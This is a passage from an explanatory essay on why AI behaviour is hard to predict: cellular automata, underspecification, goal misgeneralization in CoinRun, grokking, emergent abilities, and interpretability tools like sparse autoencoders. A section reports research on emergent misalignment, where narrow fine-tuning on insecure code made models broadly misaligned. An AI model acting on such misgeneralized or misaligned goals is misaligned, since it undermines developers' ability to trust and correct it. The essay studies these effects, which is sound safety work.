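But the equal split doesn't show what went wrong, because two robots can have the same split and need different repairs. Suppose another robot has two broken sensors, one that misses the 50 boxes on the left and one that misses the 50 on the right. Each sensor adds 50 crashes in either order, so the blame is again 50 each. If the developers repair one sensor, this robot will still crash 50 times, whereas removing one update from the delivery robot prevents all its crashes.

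They can recover the missing information by measuring the interaction directly. Let *f* be the number of crashes with a given set of faults or updates, A and B. The interaction is

*I* = *f*(A and B) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(neither).

For the delivery robot, *I* = 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100, so all the crashes depend on the combination. For the robot with broken sensors, *I* = 100 − 50 − 50 + 0 = 0. The collisions that R5's designers traced to two drives raise the same difficulty, because there might have been no good answer to the question of which drive was at fault.

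The delivery robot's failure is still not weakly emergent, because a single multiplication explains it. Chalmers makes a similar point about an XOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The gate has a property that its parts lack, but that property follows obviously from how the parts fit together.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. Twenty updates have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 possible combinations. But having many interactions does not establish the second premise. Spreading Life has as many interacting cells as Conway's game, yet a formula describes it.

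### Whether there is a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studied cellular automata, gave the second premise its best-known form. A process is computationally irreducible if no way of finding its state after, say, a million steps takes substantially less work than running them all. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Wolfram suggested such processes are at the root of our apparent inability to understand complex systems. Bedau equates computational irreducibility with weak emergence.

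Proving that a particular system is irreducible is difficult. Wolfram concentrated on elementary cellular automata, which consist of a single row of black and white cells. Each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most of the rules with complex behaviour are irreducible. But Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can.

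Conway's game has the same power, and Bedau uses this to argue that no single algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the behaviour will ever settle down. This doesn't show that any particular pattern, such as the R pentomino, lacks a shortcut. Langton's ant has one once it reaches the highway, because it then repeats the same sequence of moves and we can calculate its later position.

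Israeli and Goldenfeld, who are physicists, asked whether a system might become predictable if we stopped asking about every detail. They used coarse-graining, which replaces each block of neighbouring cells with one larger cell and then looks for a new rule that the larger cells follow. Let *a* be a row of cells and *f* the original rule. Let *P* be the way of turning each block of *N* cells into one coarse cell, and *g* the new rule. The coarse-graining works if, for every possible row,

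*P*(*f*ᴺ(*a*)) = *g*(*P*(*a*)).

The left-hand side runs the original automaton for *N* steps and then blurs the result. The right-hand side blurs the starting row and then runs the new automaton for one step. If the two always agree, someone who wants only the blurred picture can use the new rule instead of the old one.

Rule 146, whose behaviour looks random, is a good example. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three; otherwise it becomes white. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black before, so black regions shrink from their edges.

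For example, if nine cells in three blocks start out all black except the last cell, three steps of rule 146 leave the middle block black, black, white, so it counts as white. Rule 128 gives the same answer in one step, because the right-hand block already counts as white. Rule 128 omits all the fine speckle in rule 146's pattern but predicts exactly what happens to the solid blocks.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some with every type of behaviour. This damages the second premise less than it seems to. Nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible. Rule 110 has been proved irreducible, but its simple coarse-grained version is trivial. The rule never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so a description that records only that sequence goes blank after one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld also built a more convincing case by pairing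 rule 110 with rule 128 in one automaton. It becomes predictable if we look only at the rule 128 half, but that half never depended on the irreducible one.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for the remaining 16 rules, and did not know whether this was due to limited computing power or to something deeper. Four of the 16 have fairly simple, regular behaviour, so a rule can be hard to coarse-grain without looking complicated. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later extended the search among the 256 rules from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. Trying every way of colouring blocks of seven would mean checking about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, but their method ruled out most of them early and ran on an ordinary laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for the 16 rules, and they leave open whether any exist.

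The second premise may therefore be true of a system's exact behaviour but false of a less detailed description of it. A developer may have to run a million steps to find out which cell will be black at the end, but she may be able to predict changes in large regions without running them all. Rows of two-coloured cells are far simpler than any useful agent, so she can't learn from these results which of her questions about an agent have shortcuts. But she can't conclude that none do just because the agent's behaviour looks complicated.

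### Explaining from a higher level

The third premise is somewhat persuasive. Bedau acknowledges that a derivation by simulation can be so detailed and unstructured that nobody can grasp it as a whole, and that it may hide a simpler explanation. A list of everything that every cell did would not help most people understand why the R pentomino stopped growing. But there are alternatives to the full list besides a shorter derivation from the parts.

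Two patterns in the Game of Life can each send out six evenly spaced gliders in the same direction. One contains a glider gun, an arrangement of cells that fires a glider at regular intervals, for example every 46 steps. The other is an irregular heap of debris that happens to produce six gliders. In both cases, the histories of the individual cells explain what happened, but in Bedau's view the presence of the gun also explains the first case. Unlike the debris, the gun would have produced six more gliders if something had destroyed the first six, and any other arrangement of cells that formed the same kind of gun would have done the same.

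Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, examined rule 184, a cellular automaton that serves as a simple model of traffic. Each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. They grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held no cars, one or two, which correspond roughly to empty road, freely flowing traffic and a jam. The new automaton tracks jams without tracking individual cars.

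Bedau uses a traffic jam to show why an explanation based on the whole system can be better than one that traces each part. Suppose a transit strike puts so many extra cars on the roads that everyone in an office arrives late. Somebody could trace how each car blocked the one behind it, but the trace would obscure the fact that the jam would have formed with different cars too, because the strike had pushed traffic density above a critical level. Density explains the jam better because keeping it below that level would have prevented the jam.

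High-level laws also have limits. In a variant that Bedau calls 2-2 Life, a cell comes alive or survives only if exactly two of its neighbours are alive, and nearly every starting pattern grows into a spreading, chaotic mass. People learned this by watching many runs and have not derived it from the rule. Someone who knows this law can explain why one pattern spread, but can't predict which cells will be alive or be certain that an untried pattern will spread too. After 500 simulated evenings, but before someone drew the curtains, the cleaning robot's developer was in the same position.

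In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that a large-scale state that can't be derived without simulation is weakly emergent only if it is also algorithmically compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full list of its details can capture it. On this view, a developer studying emergent behaviour would always have a compact higher-level pattern to describe, even if she could not derive it from the parts.

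The six accidental gliders have no such pattern behind them. Someone could still investigate by deleting one live cell from the starting position and running the game again. If the gliders no longer appeared, she would have found a change that prevents them, but no shorter way to derive them than running the game. Deleting any one of dozens of cells might have the same effect, just as removing either update stopped the delivery robot from crashing. She would know several ways to prevent these gliders but have little idea what to look for in the next heap of debris.

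## Why training fixes what a system achieves but not how it chooses

Anyone who studies R5 or the Game of Life can at least start from the written rules, but nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows. Its developers specify what they want it to achieve, and a program adjusts the weights until it does. Many different sets of weights would usually be good enough, and networks that do equally well in training can behave differently in new situations.

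### Where the developer's decisions end

Training needs an objective, which is a formula that scores the network's outputs. When every example comes with a correct answer, the score is usually a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the answers. At each step, the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*,

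where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which it changes with the weight *w*, and η controls the size of the step. In reinforcement learning there are no correct answers, so the program makes actions more probable if they led to high rewards. The weights still change in small steps.

Imagine a version of the cleaning robot with only two weights. Let *d* be 1 if the room is dark and *b* be 1 if the battery is low, and let both be 0 otherwise. The network computes the score *w*₁*d* + *w*₂*b*, and the robot drives to its charger if the score is above 0.5. The developer wants a score of 1 when the robot should leave and 0 when it should stay. In all her training examples, the room is dark exactly when the battery is low, so the loss that matters is

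*L* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)².

Both weights affect this loss in the same way, so every step changes them by the same amount. If they start at 0.4 and 0, and η is 0.1, the first step adds 0.12 to each and the next adds 0.072. They settle at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at 0 and 0.4 instead, they settle at 0.3 and 0.7. Both robots now have a loss of zero on every training example. But if someone draws the curtains while the battery is full, the robot with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 leaves the room and the other one keeps cleaning. In a bright room with a low battery, the first robot keeps cleaning and the other one leaves.

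The developer chose the inputs, the examples, the loss and the step size, and used a random number generator to set the starting weights. She never decided whether darkness should send the robot to its charger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, says of models in general that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

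### Equally good networks that behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples the developer takes from the same source as the training data and sets aside for testing. Held-out data would not help the robot's developer, because they would contain only more cases in which the room is dark and the battery is low.

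Sometimes a model fails because the training data also reward the wrong thing. In one case that D'Amour and colleagues describe, a network trained to diagnose skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in those photographs, so we would expect other well-trained networks to rely on them too. By contrast, an underspecified pipeline might produce a model that uses the right features, but the developer can't count on getting one.

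Underspecification also affects much simpler models. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. It is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. A standard epidemic model fits the early data equally well with either pair, but predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

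To test for the problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even with such similar accuracy on ordinary images, two copies typically gave different answers for 16% of them. For a set of images that showed objects in varied settings and positions, the figure was 51%.

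Other applications gave similar results. The performance of ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. The researchers also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test but differed in how strongly they linked professions to gender. Across the versions, the correlation between these links and the actual proportion of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

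These networks are small by today's standards, but D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in a larger image model trained on far more data. They consider their method conservative because retraining with new seeds reveals only some of the possible solutions. If someone asked why one copy of ResNet-50 recognised a pixelated dog and another didn't, its developers could correctly name the different seeds as the cause, but that wouldn't help them predict what either copy would do with the next picture.

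### Reaching the coin or reaching the end

Underspecification can affect what an agent seems to be trying to do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

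The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. During training, going right had always led to the coin, so an agent that went right earned the same reward as one that looked for coins.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They infer the goal from behaviour, which can fit more than one goal. The agents could have been heading for the wall, for example, so the researchers needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description. They also found that the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future rewards had learned different substitutes for the coin.

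Similar failures occurred in other games. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, they went for the gem 89% of the time, leaving out trials where the red line was in the way. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

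The coin agents made the same mistake with several random seeds, whereas the copies of ResNet-50 had varied. The reward was consistent with both going right and finding the coin, but training consistently produced agents that went right, apparently because that is easier to learn. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. It comes from the network's design and the training method, and developers seldom know in advance which solutions it will favour.

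When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere in a level. However, CoinRun puts the coin at the end of every level unless someone modifies the game, so the shortcut always worked in the standard levels, and both teams knew to look for it. Their results show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is in agents that people use.

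### Two ways to add

Researchers using CoinRun could expose the problem by moving the coin. But sometimes no test of a network's answers can reveal how it works, because two networks can work differently and still give the same answer to every possible question.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means dividing the sum by 59 and keeping the remainder. Clocks use the same arithmetic with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models. A transformer's attention mechanism, made up of units called heads, controls how much the network draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one.

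In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already found that such networks can place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm and found that some of their networks used it.

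Other networks used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On a clock face, 11 + 1 and 10 + 2 both make 12, and both midpoints lie on the vertical line through 12. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line through the centre, so the line reveals the answer. If *a* and *b* are at the angles *wa* and *wb*, their midpoint is

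cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The pair of values on the right gives the line, which depends only on the sum, and the factor on the left gives the distance from the centre, which depends on the difference. This distance is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, so 9 + 3 and 8 + 2 both have their midpoints at the centre even though their sums differ. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers far apart on one circle are closer together on another.

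The score that a network gives to a possible answer *c* also differs between the algorithms:

- **Clock:** cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- **Pizza:** |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A Pizza network should therefore give the correct answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from a network with attention held constant. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. When they gradually changed how much attention a network could use, they found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Nobody had designed either algorithm into the networks.

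There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a developer could check every answer and still not know which algorithm a network used. She would have to examine its scores or its internal workings, and even then she might not recognise what she found. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all, and for deeper networks the figure was between 6% and 12%. The researchers left most of the remaining algorithms for others to analyse. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that, for the Pizza algorithm, the researchers confirmed what one layer does by listing its outputs for every input, which doesn't explain how the layer does it.

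McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute that the two algorithms are fundamentally different. They compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem from number theory. Suppose we know that a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each fact leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks responds to a set of possible answers that includes the correct one, and several groups together single it out. The researchers found this pattern in networks of several designs, with one to four layers.

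Both teams can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did with cellular automata. The abstract description may be enough to understand how such networks add. But predicting which sums will go wrong if part of a network is damaged requires knowing whether it uses the Pizza algorithm, because only that algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

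### Abilities that appear suddenly

Training can also surprise a developer by producing an ability abruptly. In an extreme case, Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 70%. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that some people suspected it happened only in transformers, until others observed it in different kinds of network.

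Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned the Clock algorithm, with five circles. A formula based on those circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

The team then went back through the saved stages of training. At each stage, they measured how well the network would do with only the five circles, and how badly it would do on its training examples without them. They identified three phases:

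- **Memorisation (up to about 1,400 epochs).** The network learned the answers to its training examples and made no use of the circles.
- **Circuit formation (about 1,400 to 9,400 epochs).** The network came to rely more and more on the circles, but its performance on the other pairs hardly changed.
- **Cleanup (about 9,400 to 14,000 epochs).** The memorised answers faded and accuracy on the other pairs shot up.

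Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps pushing weights towards zero, caused the cleanup. Adding with circles takes smaller weights than memorising, so weight decay favoured it. The mechanism had been forming for thousands of epochs before the test score jumped, but a developer watching only that score would not have noticed.

This explanation of a sudden ability is unusually complete, but the researchers could build their measures only because they already knew the final algorithm. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network.

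### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported a different kind of jump, between models of different sizes. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if ten tokens in a row are right, and each token is independently right with probability *p*. The probability of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

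| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 accuracy on each token still gets most ten-token answers wrong. The much smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 raises its share of correct answers from 35% to 90%. Someone who looked only at whole answers would think that the ability had appeared suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a pass mark has a similar effect, using the example of a score that rises steadily as models grow. If the test reports only whether the score is above a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1.

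According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some jumps might be genuine. Later studies have found cases that remain after a change of measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct answer on two large multiple-choice tests. This probability is a continuous measure, but it began to rise only after the models' loss on general text fell below a certain level.

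The strongest recent evidence comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this rise depended on the seed. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

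Baherwani and colleagues also found that, around the time of the jump, some attention heads had learned useful patterns, such as attending to the previous token or copying an earlier one. When the researchers transferred these patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy recovered most of the missing ability. The models were small and the tasks simple. The later copies were also saved 1,000 training steps apart, so we can't tell how sudden the changes were within that interval.

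The result suggests how both sides could be partly right. If each model acquires an ability suddenly at a random moment, and larger models tend to acquire it earlier, the proportion of models with the ability will rise gradually with size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

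Forecasts of when abilities will emerge have improved for small models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads form, using the amount of text the model processes at each step. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs. Across 30 small transformers, the order in which a simpler type of head formed almost perfectly matched the order in which the ability appeared, and the warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. However, the paper is a single-author preprint, and the method requires already knowing which internal component comes before the ability. Forecasting is less reliable for large models and practical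 tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that performance on 28 of 46 tasks didn't improve in a regular way as models grew.

Even if every jump turned out to be a product of scoring, developers would still have two problems. First, the right-hand column of the table is often the one that matters for an agent. If a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it, the agent really does go from almost always failing to nearly always succeeding. Second, a smooth curve doesn't explain what the model has learned. Nanda and colleagues make this point about the loss on general text, which falls smoothly as models grow but doesn't explain why their abilities change abruptly.

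### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that this can change a model's behaviour far beyond what the examples cover. They fine-tuned models only on examples of programming tasks completed with insecure code, meaning code that has security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises their finding that the models then became broadly misaligned when answering open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, meaning that their answers conflicted with what their developers had tried to instil.

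Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into complying with a harmful request, because the fine-tuned models could still refuse harmful requests made directly. Later experiments produced the effect in three families of models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. One experiment needed only a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that makes a very restricted change to one of the model's tables of weights.

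The examples don't require the broad change, since a model that learned to write insecure code and otherwise stayed as it was would satisfy the objective equally well. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes work from 2026 that adds a penalty to the loss to steer fine-tuning away from broad misalignment. So this is another case of underspecification, in which the usual training procedure tends to favour a solution that the developers didn't want.

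Researchers have begun to explain this by looking inside the models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation questions. This may be why the effect spreads, since a shift that helps the model produce bad code would also be present when it answers unrelated questions.

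The same team found that the misalignment affected some questions much more than others. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answer would be after fine-tuning from its activations before fine-tuning, taken when it had read the question but not yet answered it. A developer might be able to use this to estimate in advance which questions would be affected most. Zhang and colleagues also varied the schedule of one fine-tuning run to look for a solution that learned the task equally well but reduced broad misalignment, and found no strong example. It seems that changing the objective can help where changing the schedule doesn't, although they tried this on only one narrow task.

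### Tracing behaviour back to the data

If the weights come from the training data, perhaps a developer could explain an action by finding the examples responsible for it. This is the aim of training-data attribution. The influence of an example *z* on some output *f* is the difference that leaving it out would have made:

influence(*z*) = *f*(trained on all the data) − *f*(trained on all the data except *z*).

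Retraining a large model for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers use methods that need less. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers several. One searches the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word. Others estimate an example's influence from the gradients, retrain the model on a limited number of subsets of the data, or add up each example's effect over the course of training.

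Interactions complicate this formula, just as they did with the delivery robot's two updates. Suppose the two-weight cleaning robot learned from 500 identical evenings. If its developer removes any one evening and retrains the robot from the same start, the other 499 produce the same weights, so each evening's measured influence is zero. But if she removed all 500, the weights would still be 0.4 and 0, and the robot wouldn't leave a room just because it was dark. Removing large groups of examples would reveal their combined influence, but she would have to know which groups to try.

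The CoinRun experiment is a good example of what training data can explain. The agent ran past the coin because the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. When the researchers retrained agents with the coin elsewhere in 2% of the levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Retraining therefore identified a cause of the behavior and gave developers a way to fix it.

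But the data can't explain a difference between two systems that learned from the same examples. The two cleaning robots had identical training evenings, yet in a dark room with a full battery, one leaves and the other stays, because they started with different weights. For the same reason, if a developer retrains a network without certain examples and its behaviour changes, she has to repeat the comparison with several random seeds before she can attribute the change to removing them.

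Identifying the training data that caused a behavior also doesn't explain how the data caused it. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the researchers knew from the start which examples were responsible because they had chosen them. A company that traced its model's disturbing answers to insecure code in the training data could remove the code and retrain the model, but it still wouldn't know what the code had changed inside the model or which of its other datasets might have the same effect.

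## Why a neural network's parts do not correspond to readable reasons

If a developer can't tell from the training data what changed inside a model, she can look inside it directly, since she has every weight and can record every activation. R5's designers understood their robot from a record of which drives had run, because each drive did one job and had a name. A language model's units don't come with names, and naming them by watching when each becomes active mostly fails, because a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things and a single concept usually involves many units.

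### Neurons with several meanings

Naming individual neurons works for some networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which many early neurons each respond to one clear visual property, such as a curve. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence a developer would need before calling a neuron in a language model a "blue" neuron. Its activation should be large whenever the word "blue" appears and close to zero otherwise, and changing that activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Without this last check, the developer would know only that the neuron responds to the word, and the rest of the network might not use it.

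Elhage and colleagues write that neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to unrelated things. Suppose a neuron is active on legal contracts, cake recipes and the names of rivers, and a developer sees it become active just before her agent deletes a file. She can't tell which of its meanings, if any, was related to the deletion.

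Researchers have known since the 1980s that a network can represent one concept as a pattern across many neurons, each of which takes part in many other patterns. They call this a distributed representation. The activations of two neurons define a point on a plane, and the activations of 5,000 neurons define a point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. Researchers usually describe a pattern as a direction in this space. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, and the further the point lies in the feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In a well-known example, researchers took the list of numbers that a network used for "king", subtracted the list for "man", added the list for "woman", and got a result close to the list for "queen".

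In some parts of a network, there is no reason to expect individual units to mean anything. The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a running total for each token to which every layer adds its output. If someone rotated all the directions in this space and reversed the rotation in the weights that read from it, every number in the stream would change, but the model would behave exactly as before. Other layers apply a function to each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, though often they still don't.

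### Three features in two neurons

One explanation is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

Suppose the cleaning robot's network has two neurons in which to store three features: the room is dark, the battery is low, and a person is nearby. Each feature is a direction of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

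dark = (1, 0), low battery = (−0.5, 0.87), person = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activations of the two neurons are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read out a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adds the products. It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-outs (dark, low battery, person) | After the ReLU |
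|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Low battery | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Person | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Dark and low battery | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the other two read out as −0.5, the ReLU removes them, and no information is lost. When two are present, each reduces the other to half strength, so a later unit with a threshold of 0.6 would respond to neither. When all three are present, they cancel, and the network can't distinguish this from an empty, bright room with a charged robot.

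Neither neuron can be given a useful name. Neuron 2 is positive when the battery is low and negative when a person is nearby. It is zero when both are true, and when neither is true, whether or not the room is dark.

The value of this arrangement depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 99% of the inputs that contain any of them contain only one, and interference hardly matters. If each is present half the time, only 43% do. Elhage and colleagues describe a trade-off between the benefit of representing another feature and the harm from interference, and they found that it affected what networks learned. They trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped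 the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never benefited from storing more features than they had dimensions.

The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons in a real network could hold an enormous number of features with little interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. However, their experiments used made-up features, and they say it is very unclear how much of what they found applies to real networks.

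Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings don't prove it, because a 2024 experiment produced such neurons in a network that had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats storing features and computing with them as separate problems. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network could do at least one simple calculation, finding absolute values, while its features shared neurons.

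Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to stop features from sharing neurons, in which researchers made strongly active neurons in a layer suppress the others. More neurons then had a single clear meaning. But the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified those features again.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers can search for the directions. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that they train on recordings of a model's activations at one location. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into a long list *z* of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder *D* holds one direction for each feature and adds them up in those proportions to reconstruct *h*. Training minimises

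|*h* − *Dz*|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many active features, and λ sets the balance between them.

In the robot example, the second term helps choose between combinations of features that reconstruct the two neurons' activations exactly. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could come from darkness and a low battery, each at strength 1, or from darkness and a low battery, each at 1.2, with a person at 0.2. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 2.6 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first, which is the correct answer. This answer also has both features at full strength, whereas the simple read-out halved them. An autoencoder's encoder only approximates the search for the best combination, because a full search for every input would take too long.

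Researchers or another model then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from language models. Many have much clearer meanings than single neurons, and altering some of them changes the model's behaviour.

The same penalty can also produce features that the model doesn't have. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at distance 1 from the origin. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth direction, it can assign that direction to "dark with a low battery" and describe the activations with a single feature at strength 1, which halves the penalty compared with the correct answer. The "dark" feature then stays at zero in dark rooms when the battery is low, so a developer who used it to detect darkness would miss those rooms. Researchers call this "absorption". In an example from Barez and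 colleagues, a feature for words that start with S fails to activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction.

Features also split as the autoencoder gets larger. A feature that responds to "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is a useful distinction, or into several that merely detect particular words. So the number of features a developer finds depends partly on the size of the autoencoder she chose.

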